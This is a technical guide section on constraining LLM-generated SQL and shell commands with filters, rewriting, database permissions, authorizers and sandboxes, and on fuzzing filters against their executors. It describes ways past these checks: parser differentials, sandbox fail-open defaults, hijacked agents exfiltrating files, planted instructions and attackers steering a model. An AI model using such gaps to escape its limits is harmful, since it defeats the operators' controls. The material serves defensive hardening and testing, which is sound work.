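Rewriting satisfies condition five, because the text that runs comes from the tree that the filter checked. It also makes condition one much easier to meet, because the database only has to parse queries in the writer's plain style the same way the filter does. The added schemas satisfy part of condition four, because the search path no longer determines which `orders` table the query reads. Rewriting does not affect conditions two and three. If the filter skips part of the tree, the writer still copies that part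 into the new query.

A misparsed query also does less harm. Suppose the filter wrongly applies MySQL's comment rule to `SELECT 5--1` in front of a PostgreSQL database. It reads `--1` as subtracting -1 and writes `SELECT 5 - (-1)`. PostgreSQL returns 6, although the original text would have returned 5. The user may get a wrong answer, but the database has run the program the filter approved.

### The writer's dialect

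This works only if the database parses the new query into the approved tree. For example, if the code that writes the query leaves out the spaces in `5 - -1`, it produces `5--1`, and PostgreSQL treats everything after the 5 on that line as a comment. Rewriting has then created a parser differential that the original query didn't have.

Missing parentheses can break the policy directly:

```sql
SELECT amount FROM orders WHERE region = 'north' AND (amount > 1000 OR amount < 10);
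SELECT amount FROM orders WHERE region = 'north' AND amount > 1000 OR amount < 10;
```

Suppose the filter approved the first query and a faulty writer produced the second. SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so the second query returns small orders from every region.

The meaning of double quotes depends on the database engine. A writer might put every column name in double quotes, as the SQL standard allows, but MySQL's default mode treats double-quoted text as a string. The condition `"region" <> 'south'` then compares two fixed strings, which always differ, so the query returns the south's orders along with the rest. A writer for MySQL has to use backticks instead.

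Real writers have had similar bugs. pglast's *Changes* lists a fix for the precedence of boolean expressions in September 2019. Version 4.0, from December 2022, printed fewer parentheses, and the developers fixed mistakes that this caused a week later and again a year later. In May 2026 they fixed the handling of function names that are also SQL keywords. A filter's writer should print every parenthesis, however ugly the result. (The same change log shows that before version 3.11, pglast's class for walking trees skipped nodes in lists inside lists, which is where PostgreSQL puts function calls in `FROM`.)

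PostgreSQL has no built-in function for turning a parse tree back into SQL, according to the maintainers of pgsql-parser, a similar library for JavaScript. A developer who uses PostgreSQL's own parser therefore still needs separate code for this step.

The comparison near the end of the code above catches many of these mistakes by parsing the new query and refusing it if the tree has changed. pglast's `safety_belt` option, which is off by default, makes the same comparison. But if the trees differ, it issues a warning and returns the original statement, according to pglast's *API documentation*. That suits a program for tidying SQL, but a filter that relied on it would run the text it was supposed to discard.

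The comparison must also use the parsing rules of the database that will run the query. Under MySQL's rules, `5--1` parses as a subtraction and passes, but PostgreSQL still returns 5. *Add regression tests for DDL deparse* (Sawada, 2026) proposes a stronger test for a writer being developed for PostgreSQL. The test runs each rewritten command in place of the original and uses PostgreSQL's existing tests to detect any difference.

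PostgreSQL's `postgres_fdw` extension, which makes tables on another server look local, already rewrites queries in everyday use by building the SQL that it sends to that server. According to a comment in PostgreSQL's *deparse.c*, the code can write only the node types that its developers consider safe to send, so it works as an allowlist. The extension adds schemas to names outside `pg_catalog` and sets the remote search path to `pg_catalog` alone. The conditions it sends can use only functions and operators that are built in or belong to a listed extension, "to reduce the risk of misexecution", according to PostgreSQL's manual.

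According to the manual, the local server may still send a built-in function that an older remote server doesn't have, which causes an error. The writer has to match the engine's version as well as its dialect.

### HeimdaLLM's repairs

HeimdaLLM, a query checker, combines rewriting with a narrow grammar. The grammar accepts only `SELECT` statements, excluding those that create tables or lock rows. Queries can combine tables only through inner joins on equal values. The developer lists the permitted columns and functions.

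The tool also repairs some queries that would otherwise fail. Suppose the policy hides order numbers and allows at most 100 rows:

```sql
SELECT o.id, o.region, o.amount FROM orders o
```

HeimdaLLM would remove the forbidden column from the tree, add the limit and write this:

```sql
SELECT o.region, o.amount FROM orders o LIMIT 100
```

After repairing a query, HeimdaLLM checks it in full. Its *SQL Reconstruction* explains that the repairs remove columns only from the list of results. A forbidden column in the `WHERE` clause still causes a refusal, which is sensible because deleting a condition would change which rows the query returns.

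Andrew Moffat, who wrote HeimdaLLM, has not published a false-rejection rate for it. HeimdaLLM's *Reconstruction* reports only that queries failed often during development, mainly because of missing or incorrect limits and forbidden columns. Automatically correcting the limits and removing the forbidden columns probably saves many queries, but it can also mislead people. A user who sees 100 orders may take them for the complete list, so the application should show what it changed.

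An auditor should look at three details of this design. A developer can supply several validators, but HeimdaLLM's *Bifrost* requires only one of them to accept a query, so adding a second can loosen the policy. The tool also changes placeholders to suit the driver after validation, so condition five holds only if that small piece of code is correct. In one documented repair, the new query gives the table `users` the alias `u` but refers to `users.id`. PostgreSQL rejects such a query because the alias hides the table's own name. Parsing the query again wouldn't reveal the mistake, since its syntax is valid.

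HeimdaLLM's *FAQ* advises against using the tool on production systems without a careful risk assessment until an independent audit is complete. The tool's parser is also separate from the databases' parsers, so the developer still has to test whether they agree.

### Templates and query builders

The model doesn't have to write SQL at all. With the action-selector pattern, it fills in the blanks in a query that a person wrote:

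```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales.orders WHERE region = %s AND date >= %s
```

The model chooses this query by name and supplies a region and a date. If the driver sends those values separately from the SQL, as Psycopg normally does, the database never parses them as code. A developer can test the query in advance on the actual database to confirm that the first three conditions hold for any permitted values. The application still has to control the session's settings and check that the person may see the chosen region.

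Placeholders can stand only for values, so if users want to choose the column to sort by, the application has to take the column name from a fixed list. The number of templates also grows quickly. Two calculations, three ways of grouping and four kinds of date range already require 24 templates. At that point it is easier to write a *query builder*, a program that assembles SQL from a set of choices.

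Microsoft chose this approach for its own MCP server. *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes seven tools for jobs such as reading, updating and adding up records. The model fills in a tool's fields, and a query builder writes the SQL. The server doesn't let the model write free-form SQL, because models are most likely to make subtle errors in complex queries, which Microsoft acknowledges are often the ones people want help with.

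The builder doesn't make the assistant read-only. All seven tools are on by default, including those that delete records and run stored procedures, and the example configuration gives anonymous users every permission on a table of customers. The sales assistant's developers would switch off every tool except those that describe, read and add up data, and would grant only read permission.

The loss in usefulness depends on how predictable the questions are. A few templates may cover most of what a sales team asks every Monday, but they won't help an analyst trying to find out why sales fell.

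### Grammar-constrained generation

A compromise is to let the model write SQL but restrict it to a small grammar as it writes. A language model produces text one piece, or token, at a time. Before each choice, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *grammar-constrained generation*, the software that runs the model rules out every token that can't continue a permitted query.

Under the small SQL grammar for totals and averages, a model that has written `SELECT SUM (` can continue only with `amount`. It can't name another table or open a comment, so the filter never has to reject a query for doing either, and no retry loop is needed.

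However, the model can no longer write a query outside the grammar, even when the question needs one. If someone asks which region has grown fastest, it may write a query for total sales by region because that is the closest query the grammar permits. The query is valid and safe, but it doesn't answer the question. An ordinary filter would have refused the more complex query, and the user would have known something was wrong. The grammar should therefore include a fixed reply that means "no permitted query answers this".

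The application also has to confirm that the model finished the query. If a length limit cuts it off after `FROM orders`, the result is still valid SQL, but it lacks the condition limiting it to one region. The developer should still check the finished text with the filter, which takes very little compute and guards against errors in the software that applies the grammar.

TypeFox (2025), which makes tools for building programming languages, has worked on deriving these grammars automatically from a language's definition. Deriving the filter from the same definition would keep it consistent with the grammar.

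Checking each token takes about 40 milliseconds, compared with 18 for the model itself, according to BestHub's *How Constrained Decoding Guarantees 100% Correct SQL from Large Language Models*. At that speed, a 50-token query would take two seconds longer. These figures come from a single benchmark, and the delay depends heavily on the grammar and the software. The title also overstates the result, since the benchmark's claim covers only syntax and required conditions, and a query can satisfy both and still answer the wrong question.

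### Permissions in the database

Every method so far tries to control which query reaches the database. Permissions limit what happens when the wrong one does. In PostgreSQL, accounts are called *roles*, and the sales assistant needs one with very few rights:

```sql
CREATE ROLE sales_reader LOGIN;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO sales_reader;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA sales TO sales_reader;
GRANT SELECT (region, date, amount) ON sales.orders TO sales_reader;
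ALTER ROLE sales_reader SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

This closely follows the advice AWS gave on September 4, 2026, when it disclosed the first of the flaws in its PostgreSQL server. AWS calls a role with minimal privileges the strongest control, because "the database itself enforces the boundary regardless of what SQL reaches it". For read-only use, it recommends giving the role the rights to connect, use the necessary schemas and read their tables, and setting the role's transactions to read-only. It warns against connecting as a superuser or the main administrator. Such accounts can ignore row-level security, read stored credentials and end other people's sessions. AWS still recommends keeping its denylist as a second layer.

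The role above is stricter than AWS suggests because it can read only three columns of one table. Column permissions also prevent a less obvious leak. According to HeimdaLLM's documentation, a person who can't select a column may still learn its contents by using it in a condition and watching which rows come back. HeimdaLLM searches the tree for such uses, while PostgreSQL requires permission to read a column anywhere a query uses it, including in a `WHERE` clause.

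These permissions handle most of the earlier examples for the five conditions. The inner query on `targets` fails because the role can't read that table. The call to `nextval` fails because the role has no rights to the invoice counter. If the search path leads to an archive, the query fails unless the role can read the archive too. The permissions apply however a filter would have parsed `"region"`, because the database doesn't rely on the filter's prediction.

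The last line of the example sets only a default, which a session can change. PostgreSQL lets a transaction switch from read-only to read-write until it runs its first query, as Eisentraut and Lane (2016) discuss in *SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE affects SET TRANSACTION READ ONLY*. The setting is still worth having because it stops writes by functions such as `region_total`, which the role's lack of write permission doesn't prevent.

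### Each salesperson's own region

Column permissions apply to every row, so they can't confine a salesperson to one region. Row-level security can. The simplest safe arrangement gives each region its own database role, with the same rights as `sales_reader`:

```sql
ALTER TABLE sales.orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY north_only ON sales.orders
  FOR SELECT TO sales_north USING (region = 'north');
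```

When the user is from the north, the application signs in as `sales_north`. PostgreSQL then applies the condition to the table itself, so an `OR` in the generated query can't add rows from other regions.

Many applications use one role for all users and keep each user's region in a session setting, which the policy reads. This needs fewer accounts, but generated SQL may be able to change the setting. Separate roles avoid that problem if the application signs in directly as the right role. Switching to that role from a shared account isn't enough, because generated SQL could switch back.

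According to PostgreSQL's manual, these policies never apply to superusers or roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute, and they normally don't apply to a table's owner. A developer who tests the policy while signed in as the owner will therefore see every region and may think the policy doesn't work. Connecting the assistant as the owner is a more serious mistake, because the assistant then has no row limits. The test should use the assistant's own account.

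For some applications, Moffat instead favors giving each user a separate SQLite file that contains only that user's data (HeimdaLLM's *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL*). A query can't reveal rows that aren't in the file. For the sales assistant, this could be a nightly export for each region, if day-old answers are good enough. The application still has to stop queries from opening other files, and somebody has to rebuild the exports whenever the tables change.

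### SQLite's authorizer

SQLite has no user accounts, but it can ask the application for permission while it compiles a query. The application registers a function called an *authorizer*. SQLite calls the function for each action that the query needs, such as reading a column or calling a function. In Python, an authorizer for the sales assistant looks like this:

```python
def authorize(action, arg1, arg2, database, source):
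    if action == sqlite3.SQLITE_SELECT:
        return sqlite3.SQLITE_OK
    if action == sqlite3.SQLITE_READ and arg1 == "orders":
        if arg2 in ("region", "date", "amount", ""):
            return sqlite3.SQLITE_OK
    if action == sqlite3.SQLITE_FUNCTION and arg2 in ("sum", "avg", "count"):
        return sqlite3.SQLITE_OK
    return sqlite3.SQLITE_DENY

connection.set_authorizer(authorize)
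```

The empty string covers queries such as `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders`, which use a table without reading any particular column. Anything the function doesn't permit causes an error.

The authorizer is an allowlist that uses the engine's own parse. A filter needs the table's column list to tell whether SQLite will treat `"region"` as a column or a string. The authorizer doesn't need that list, because SQLite requests permission for a read only if it has resolved the name to a column. The authorizer also covers every part of the query without a hand-written tree walk, but the developer still has to know what each permitted function does.

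The function can also return `SQLITE_IGNORE`, which makes SQLite replace the values of a forbidden column with nulls. This hides the data, but a total or average of those values will be wrong or missing and SQLite won't report an error, so refusing the query is usually better.

According to SQLite's *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks*, SQLite may recompile a query during execution if the database's structure has changed, so the authorizer has to stay in place until the query finishes. A connection can have only one authorizer, and registering another replaces it. If a library registers its own on the same connection, the limits set by the application's authorizer no longer apply.

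According to the documentation for Diesel, a Rust database library, SQLite reports which view or trigger caused an access. An authorizer can therefore let a reviewed view read a table but refuse direct queries on that table.

SQLite's developers also recommend using a defensive mode for SQL from untrusted sources, which stops ordinary SQL from deliberately corrupting the database file. They also suggest lowering the limits on input size, which helps against queries meant to overload the program (SQLite's security advice).

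### Sandboxes for commands

For shell commands, the operating system has to set the limits. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, commands can write only in the working folder and its subfolders, and can connect only to approved network addresses. Every program that a command starts has the same limits, so it matters much less that a rule allowing `timeout` also allows whatever `timeout` runs.

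The limits on files and the network depend on each other. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that without a network limit, a hijacked agent could send out private files, and that without a file limit, it could alter parts of the system to get network access. By default, sandboxed commands can still read most files on the computer, so protecting private keys also requires blocking access to the folder that holds them.

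Two of the defaults fail open. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator sets `failIfUnavailable`. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may also submit a request to run it outside. That request goes through the usual permission rules, so the decision again depends on shell parsing or on a user who may be tired of approval prompts. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false removes this option.

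The network limit checks only the name of the requested host and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. If the list of allowed hosts includes a site where anyone can upload files, a command can send data there. Some local connections are also dangerous. For example, a command with access to the socket that controls Docker, a program for running isolated software, effectively controls the whole computer.

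A sandbox also doesn't protect the user when files changed inside it are later run outside it. For example, a command may edit a build script in the project folder, as the policy allows, and a developer may later run that script with full permissions. The team should review any file changed in the sandbox before running it outside.

### Whether the filter is still needed

For the sales assistant, a well-configured account makes the filter nearly unnecessary. If its developers have time for only one of the two, they should configure the account. They can do that in an afternoon, and the account's limits will still hold when a model writes code that nobody expected.

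Moffat takes almost the opposite view. He considers only separate databases and static analysis (checking the query's text) "theoretically complete", and recommends a read-only account as an addition. This overrates static analysis. A checker can enforce a more detailed policy than an account can, but only if it meets the five conditions, and the published flaws show how often one of them fails.

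Permissions still leave gaps, one of which is that they don't limit how much work a query can do. If `orders` has 100,000 rows, joining the table to itself without a condition produces 10 billion combinations, all from data that the role may read. PostgreSQL can stop a query after a set time, but an ordinary session can change that setting, so the application should keep its own timer and cancel slow queries from outside the session. A filter can also refuse joins without a condition before they run.

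Functions such as `region_total` are another gap because they run with their owner's rights. The developer can withdraw the right to call them, and the filter's allowlist can refuse any that are still callable. The filter also blocks queries with rarely used features, since an undiscovered bug in the engine could let such a query bypass the permissions.

Permissions don't restrict the purpose of an allowed action either. If a support assistant may change order statuses, the database will accept a statement that cancels the order a customer asked about, but also one that cancels every order in the table. A template with a blank for a single order number prevents the second case. The cancellation could still come from a planted instruction rather than the customer, so the application should ask the customer to confirm.

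Finally, data can go to the wrong place even after a permitted query. An assistant might be allowed to read a customer's address but then email it to someone else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that links in a model's reply can carry private data to an outside server. Neither the database nor an SQL filter can catch these leaks, because they happen after the query. The code that sends emails and displays replies has to restrict recipients and links.

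The rules can be divided among the layers like this:

| Rule | Layer to rely on | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Change no stored data | Database role without write rights | Read-only mode; a filter that permits only `SELECT` |
| Read only certain tables and columns | Role's permissions, or SQLite's authorizer | Filter, for clearer error messages |
| Read only one's own rows | Row-level security, with a role for each group | Separate copies of the data |
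| Call only reviewed functions | Filter's allowlist, or SQLite's authorizer | Withdrawing the right to call the others |
| Run the query that the filter approved | Rewriting from the checked tree | Parsing the result again |
| Run one statement per request | Prepared statement | Filter that counts statements |
| Use limited time and memory | Engine's limits and the application's timer | Filter that refuses joins without a condition |
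| Change one record at a time | Template written by a person | Confirmation by the user |
| Write files and connect only where permitted | Operating-system sandbox | Command filter |
| Send results only to permitted places | Code that sends or displays them | Fewer readable columns |

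## Testing a filter for disagreement with its executor

A team that relies on a filter to enforce a rule, such as which functions a query may call, needs evidence that the filter correctly predicts what the database will do. Nobody can prove this for a full-size engine, but an auditor can run many thousands of queries on a spare copy of the engine and study each case in which the filter's prediction was wrong.

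### Comparing two programs

Testing usually requires knowing the right answer to each test. *Differential testing* avoids this by giving the same input to two or more programs that should behave alike and looking for differences. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer company DIGITAL used it on C compilers. A program wrote random C code, and the testers compiled it with several compilers and compared the results. When the results differed, a person worked out which compiler was wrong. Most of the bugs were in the compilers that DIGITAL was comparing with its own.

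Deciding which parser is right is easier when testing a filter. The database is right by definition, because how it executes a query determines what happens to the data. If the filter and the database depart from the SQL standard in the same way, the filter's prediction is still correct.

Shared errors do matter when they concern a query's effects. Suppose the filter's author and the tester both believe that `nextval` only reads data. The filter permits the call, the tester never checks whether it advanced the sequence, and the test passes. Comparing parse trees is also uninformative if the filter uses the engine's own parser, because the trees will always match, regardless of what the filter does with them.

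Differential testing can't reveal a disagreement on a query that nobody ran, so the choice of queries largely determines what an audit can find.

### Collecting the queries

The first queries to test are those in the project's own logs. The logs should contain every query the model wrote, including refused queries and retries, exactly as the application received it. These queries show how the filter performs in ordinary use, and the harmless ones it refused can be used to calculate the false-rejection rate.

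The second source is the engine's regression tests, which its developers run to check that old features still work. These tests cover features that a sales team may never use but a model might, though they still leave gaps. *Parser Knows Best* (Liang and Hu, 2025) reports a MySQL crash caused by combining two kinds of index in a temporary table. MySQL's official tests combined them only once, in an ordinary table.

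Liang and Hu found the crash with ParserFuzz, a *fuzzer*, which is a program that automatically produces large numbers of test inputs. ParserFuzz reads the grammar files from which a database's parser is built and writes random statements that follow the grammar. It keeps any statement that makes the database run code no earlier statement had reached, and builds new tests from it. ParserFuzz found 81 previously unknown bugs in five databases. Liang and Hu used it to look for crashes, but an auditor can use the same method to write queries for comparing the filter with the executor.

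A grammar file describes tokens, so a fuzzer that always puts a space between them will never write `5--1`. The auditor therefore needs a second set of tests that varies spaces, comments, quotation marks and backslashes. McKeeman's team wrote a separate grammar for the tokens of C, and found a compiler that rejected a number because it had too many leading zeros. The team also added or deleted a random character or word in its valid programs. These almost-valid programs are useful for testing a filter, because parsers often disagree about text that both should reject.

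McKeeman calls configuration files and command-line options "forgotten inputs". The auditor should run the tests under the recorded settings, then repeat some of them after changing each setting that the application doesn't hold constant.

### Running them on a disposable copy

The copy should have the same engine version, settings and driver as the live system, but invented data and no network access. The auditor restores it after every test because one query can affect the next. Each table should contain values that appear nowhere else, so that the auditor can tell which table a result came from.

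The tests should go through the whole application, from the model's raw reply to the database. Ali and Smith note that it is hard to separate a parser from the code around it, and testing the parser alone would miss mistakes in extraction, rewriting and retries.

If the database account used for the tests can't write, a write query that gets past the filter will produce only a permission error, which is easy to overlook. The auditor can run the tests once with the assistant's real account, to test the whole system, and once with an account that can write, to test the filter alone. In the second run, the database will carry out any write the filter misses.

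For each query, the auditor sends the database the text that the application would send. If the filter refuses a query, the auditor sends the original text anyway to see what the query would have done.

| Filter | Database | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Stays within the policy | No visible failure, but the trees may still differ |
| Accepts | Breaks the policy | The filter is unsound |
| Accepts | Returns an error | The parsers may disagree about what is valid |
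| Refuses | Stays within the policy | False rejection |
| Refuses | Breaks the policy or returns an error | Correct refusal |

### Comparing trees and effects

Comparing whether programs accept an input is easiest, but it isn't enough. Kallus and Smith (2023) tested programs that parse web addresses. They point out that earlier comparison tools checked only exit codes, which mainly show whether a program succeeded. Kallus and Smith also compared the programs' output, and found bugs in several parsers, including the one in Python's standard library.

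Two parsers rarely use the same names for the parts of a tree, so the auditor has to convert both trees to a common form. Möller, Weißberg and colleagues (2024) did this for JSON. Its specification is too loose to settle every case, so they based the common form on what most parsers agreed on. For an SQL filter, it may be enough to extract what the policy depends on, such as tables, columns, functions and statement types.

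An and colleagues compared SQLGlot with PostgreSQL's own parser on 1,207 queries from PostgreSQL's tests. They also tried a simpler check, which parses and prints a query, then repeats the process and looks for changes. SQLGlot's PostgreSQL mode passed that check on 88.0% of the queries, and almost all the failures were parse errors, which a filter that fails closed would refuse. But the table names it found matched PostgreSQL's on only 79.4% of the queries. The gap suggests that SQLGlot parsed some queries without error but found the wrong tables, although part of it may come from how the names were extracted. These figures are for SQLGlot 25.22, so a developer using another version should repeat the comparison.

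Printing a parsed query back as text may not reveal that the parser built the wrong syntax tree. In PostgreSQL, `int2 '2'` converts the text "2" to a small integer. The parser from An and colleagues parsed it as a column but printed exactly the same text.

Where the engine doesn't provide its tree, the result of a harmless query may reveal it:

```sql
SELECT 3 * 2 || '7';
```

Given `3 * 2 || 7`, SQLite joins 2 and 7 before multiplying and returns 81. PostgreSQL multiplies first and returns 67, while MySQL treats `||` as "or" and returns true. An and colleagues found that SQLGlot applied `||` last in every dialect, which is wrong for SQLite.

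Other effects need their own instruments. In SQLite, an authorizer can record every table and function that a query uses. In PostgreSQL, the auditor can compare all the stored data before and after a query, including counters. For shell commands, the auditor can replace each permitted program on the copy with a script that prints its arguments:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
printf '[%s]\n' "$@"
```

The output is the list that the real program would have received, which can be compared with the filter's list. The Python interpreter can report events, such as opening a file or importing a module, to a function called an audit hook.

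### Finding the cause

A failing query from a fuzzer may be hundreds of words long, so the auditor should shorten it before studying it. McKeeman's team had a program try 23 kinds of cut, such as removing a statement, and keep each one that left the difference in place. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines of C to a few. The five conditions for soundness then help locate the cause:

1. Compare the text in the database's log with the text that the filter approved. If they differ, condition five has failed.
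2. Run the query again in a new session with the recorded settings. If the difference disappears, condition four has failed.
3. Compare the two trees. If they differ, condition one has failed.
4. List the nodes that the filter visited. If any are missing, condition two has failed.
5. If the filter visited every node and still predicted the wrong effect, condition three has failed.

The shortened query becomes a permanent test, stored with the cause of the disagreement and the expected decision. McKeeman recommends also turning it into a template that produces many similar cases. For example, if a filter missed a function call in the `FROM` clause, the template should place a call everywhere the grammar allows one.

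### PickleFuzzer

The closest measured case concerns *pickle*, Python's own format for saving objects, which people often use to share machine learning models. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the object, so loading one can run harmful code. Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face therefore scan pickle files and warn users about suspicious ones. Here the scanner is the filter, and the Python code that loads the file is the executor.

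*PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) compares Python's three built-in pickle file readers with each other, because pickle has no official specification to test them against. Two of the readers load files, one written in Python and a faster one written in C. The third, `pickletools`, lists a file's instructions without running them, and all the public scanners that Applegate and Kellas knew of depend on it.

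They wrote a grammar after studying the readers' code. It sorts the instructions into four groups:

- instructions without arguments
- instructions whose arguments have a fixed length
- instructions with one argument that gives the length of the next
- instructions whose argument ends at a marker, such as a line break

Each test file contained up to 20 random instructions with valid arguments, followed by a stop instruction. PickleFuzzer also varied two settings, including the text encoding. To keep the tests safe and repeatable, it replaced everything a file tried to import with a harmless stand-in.

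For each file, PickleFuzzer recorded which readers stopped with an error. It ignored the type of error, because the readers use different types for the same problem. For the two loaders, it also compared the contents of three internal storage areas, which required changing about 150 lines of code to make them visible.

In a week-long run, PickleFuzzer recorded more than 42 million files on which the readers disagreed, but these reflected only 13 distinct discrepancies, all found in the first six minutes. A 12-hour run with larger inputs found one more, for a total of 14. The C loader differed from the other two readers in nine of them, `pickletools` in four and the Python loader in one.

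Four of the 14 could let a harmful file past a scanner. In all four, `pickletools` stopped with an error on a file that at least one loader accepted, and a scanner may raise no alarm after such an error. A scanner that flagged every file it couldn't parse would have caught all four.

Applegate and Kellas reported the discrepancies to the Python Software Foundation and also submitted the four serious ones to a bug bounty program, which paid $750. By the time of publication, Python's developers had fixed six of the 14, including three of the serious ones. They decided against fixing some others, partly because they didn't think the extra checks were worthwhile. Without a specification, it was also often unclear which reader should change.

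A researcher who hadn't seen the fuzzer's results spent about 60 hours reading the same code and also found 14 discrepancies, ten of which the fuzzer had found. Of the four that only the researcher found, one could also get a file past scanners. Two required very large numbers, which the fuzzer didn't happen to generate. The other two required an exact relation between a number in the file and the file's size, which Applegate and Kellas estimate would arise by chance about once in 256 tries. That should have happened many times in a week, so perhaps PickleFuzzer discarded these two as duplicates of a similar discrepancy.

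PickleFuzzer checked `pickletools` only for errors, so it would not have detected a file that all three readers accepted but that `pickletools` listed incorrectly. Failing closed doesn't stop such a file, just as it doesn't stop `SELECT 5--1`.

*Applications of Language-Theoretic Security Towards System Security* (Ali, 2025), a Dartmouth College dissertation, also has a chapter on fuzzing for parser differentials. Another chapter covers testing whether a single parser is correct, using inputs built from a grammar. Testing for differentials is more important for a filter, because a parser can follow its own grammar perfectly and still parse code differently from the database.

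### What a clean run shows

Suppose the auditor runs *n* queries from the model and the filter makes no mistakes. The true failure rate *p* may still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same expression that gave the risk of a disagreement over many programs. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies

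> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

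| Clean tests | Upper bound | Failures this allows in a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 60 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A service that runs 10,000 queries a day and has passed 50,000 clean tests could therefore still have about four failures a week.

Only queries drawn from the model's ordinary output count toward *n*. A million queries from a fuzzer can find disagreements, but they don't show how often the model will cause one. Ten rewrites of one refused query aren't ten independent tests either. If a test fails and the developer fixes the filter, the old queries no longer support the bound, because the developer has adjusted the filter to pass those tests. The count has to start again with new queries.

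### When someone steers the model

Like the earlier one-in-a-million estimate, this bound doesn't apply once an attacker can influence what the model writes. Suppose two filters have each passed 10,000 tests, but one is sound and the other misreads a single strange construction that the model never uses on its own. Both have the same bound of 0.03%, but an attacker who can get the model to write that construction will get past the second filter. More tests of the model's ordinary output wouldn't reveal the difference.

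If the filter and the database are both open source, the auditor should assume that an attacker can run the same search for disagreements. PickleFuzzer needed only minutes on one ordinary computer. Fuzzing is still worth doing because it lets the developer fix the disagreements that are easiest to find. For the rest, the developer has to rely on a smaller permitted language, rewriting and account permissions.

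### When to test again

A test result applies only to the versions and settings that the auditor tested. Each of these changes calls for a new run:

| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| Engine version | Everything, with the new version's regression tests and grammar |
| Driver or connection pool | The whole path from the filter to the database's log |
| Setting that affects parsing | The comparison of trees, especially for quotation marks, backslashes and comments |
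| Parser library | The old and new versions on all saved queries, with a review of every tree that changed |
| Model or prompt | A new sample of the model's queries, with *n* starting again from zero |
| Permitted function, view or table | Queries that use it, with a check of their effects |

The permanent tests should run after every change to the filter's code. They take little time, so the team can also run them every night, which may catch an unannounced upgrade.

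### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer doesn't need to have written the filter to work through this list. If there is no evidence that a protection exists, the reviewer should treat it as absent until someone produces that evidence.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| What does the filter guarantee? | A written policy that names the engine, version, driver, account and settings |
| Does the record match the live system? | Version and settings, read through the application's own connection |
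| Does the filter fail closed? | Tests in which parsing fails, the filter crashes and the filter times out, each ending in a refusal |
| Do the filter and the engine parse alike? | Results on the engine's regression tests, with parse errors and differing trees counted separately |
| Does the filter check the whole tree? | Tests that put a forbidden function call everywhere the grammar allows an expression |
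| Has someone reviewed what each permitted function and view does? | The allowlist, with a reviewer and date for each entry |
| Can one request affect the next? | A test that changes a harmless setting and then reads it in a second request |
| Does the checked query run unchanged? | The filter's log beside the database's log, including retries and row limits |
| What happens after a policy refusal? | The retry code and the limit on further attempts |
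| What if the filter misses something? | The account's permissions, and a write that fails on the copy with the filter switched off |
| How often might the filter fail in ordinary use? | The model's name, the number of its queries tested and the resulting bound |
| How many harmless queries does the filter refuse? | The false-rejection rate on logged queries |
| Do old mistakes stay fixed? | A permanent test for each past failure, with its cause |
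| Are the results current? | The date of the last full run, and the dates of later changes |
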